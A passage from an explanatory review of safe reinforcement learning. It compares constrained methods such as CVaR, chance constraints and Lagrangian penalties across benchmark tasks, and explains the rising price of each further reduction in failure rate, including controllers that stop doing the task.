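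McCarthy and colleagues compared limits on average cost with limits on tail cost, rather than failure rate, in heating and cooling a building. The expected-cost method had a reward of −606. The two CVaR methods, which protect against the worst 5% of episodes, had penalties more than twice as large, with rewards of −1,418 for WCSAC and −1,299 for ORAC. But the expected-cost method didn't meet even its weaker requirement, since its average cost was 773 and the limit was 720. Meeting that limit would probably have lowered its reward and narrowed the gap.

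The comparison between the two CVaR methods is more informative because the cost in their worst 5% of episodes was almost the same. ORAC's reward was 118 points higher, so roughly that much of WCSAC's lost reward came from inefficient training rather than the safety requirement.

Chen and colleagues compared two constrained methods with unconstrained training on two Safety Gym tasks. For the simulated car, unconstrained training returned 17.7, the chance-constrained method 14.6 and the expected-cost method 7.9. The chance-constrained method also had a better safety score than the expected-cost method. For a simpler robot, the returns were 14.8, 6.8 and 5.6 in the same order, but the last two are too close to separate because each varied by about 6 points between runs.

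### The price of the next reduction in risk

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the rate at which the best possible return falls as the required level of safety rises, measured at the chosen limit. In the navigation task at 95% safety, λ settled near 20 with one gradient estimate and near 10 with the other. Raising safety by one percentage point would therefore lower the return, which is about −40, by between 0.1 and 0.2 points. These figures are only a rough guide, since the two values of λ differ by a factor of two.

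It also holds only for a small change. Suppose a fourth invented controller, D, never moves. It never fails, and its return is 0. If the designer may mix controllers at random, the cheapest ways to reduce the failure rate are:

| Change | Failure rate | Mean return | Price per percentage point | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to C | 2% to 0.5% | 94 to 89.5 | 3 | 300 |
| From C to D | 0.5% to 0% | 89.5 to 0 | 179 | 17,900 |

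At a limit of 1%, λ is 300, and tightening the limit to 0.9% lowers the mean return by 0.3 points. λ stays at 300 until the limit reaches 0.5%, then becomes about 60 times higher. To meet a limit of 0.1%, the designer would have to use D in 80% of episodes, and the mean return would be 17.9. The designer could not have predicted this from the value of λ at 1%.

Each further reduction in failures lowers average performance more, because training first removes the failures it can prevent with little loss of performance. A car can avoid many crashes by giving up a few risky shortcuts. The remaining crashes may come from events it can barely influence, such as another driver running a red light, and it can avoid those only by driving less.

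McCarthy and colleagues' results on their harder robot task, in which a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, suggest a similar rise:

| Training | Reward | Mean cost, worst 25% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, α = 50% | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| WCSAC, α = 25% | 10.1 | 11.4 |

The first change lowered the cost of the worst episodes by 19.6 and the reward by 0.4, a loss of 0.02 points of reward per unit of cost removed. The second lowered the cost by 5.1 and the reward by 4.1, or 0.8 points per unit. Rewards varied by about 4 points between training runs, so both ratios are uncertain, especially the first.

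Values of λ from different methods aren't comparable, because they depend on what the penalty applies to. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a standard Lagrangian method penalizes the cost of every episode and needs a λ of 2.6 to make the traveller prefer the first route. Their own method penalizes only episodes that exceed the limit, and needs a λ of 1.1 to produce the same controller.

### Controllers that stop doing the task

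When the penalty is high enough, doing nothing can become the best strategy. With the direct constraint, Chen and Paternain's car reached 97% safety on the goal-reaching task, but its return was 0.01, compared with 4.46 for unconstrained training. This task rewards the car for moving closer to the goal, so a return of 0.01 means it made essentially no progress.

A large drop in return can come from the safety requirement itself or from failed training. Training has failed if another controller gets more return and is at least as safe. This was the case for the ball in the corridor, where the direct version gave up almost all of its return and still failed in 39% of episodes, while the windowed version kept much more return and failed in 13%. For the car, no other method reached 97% safety, so the cause of the drop remains unclear.

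Training also clearly failed in the guarded maze, where WCSAC often took neither path. The controller loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal. Apart from a small exploration bonus, it scores −32 if it never reaches the goal and at least −16 if it does. The requirement can't be the reason for this loss of 16 points or more, since the long path meets it.

A robot that never moves has a perfect safety record on many tasks, so reporting only failures and safety costs would hide its poor performance. For an insulin pump, however, doing nothing is itself a failure, because the patient's glucose rises to dangerous levels without insulin.
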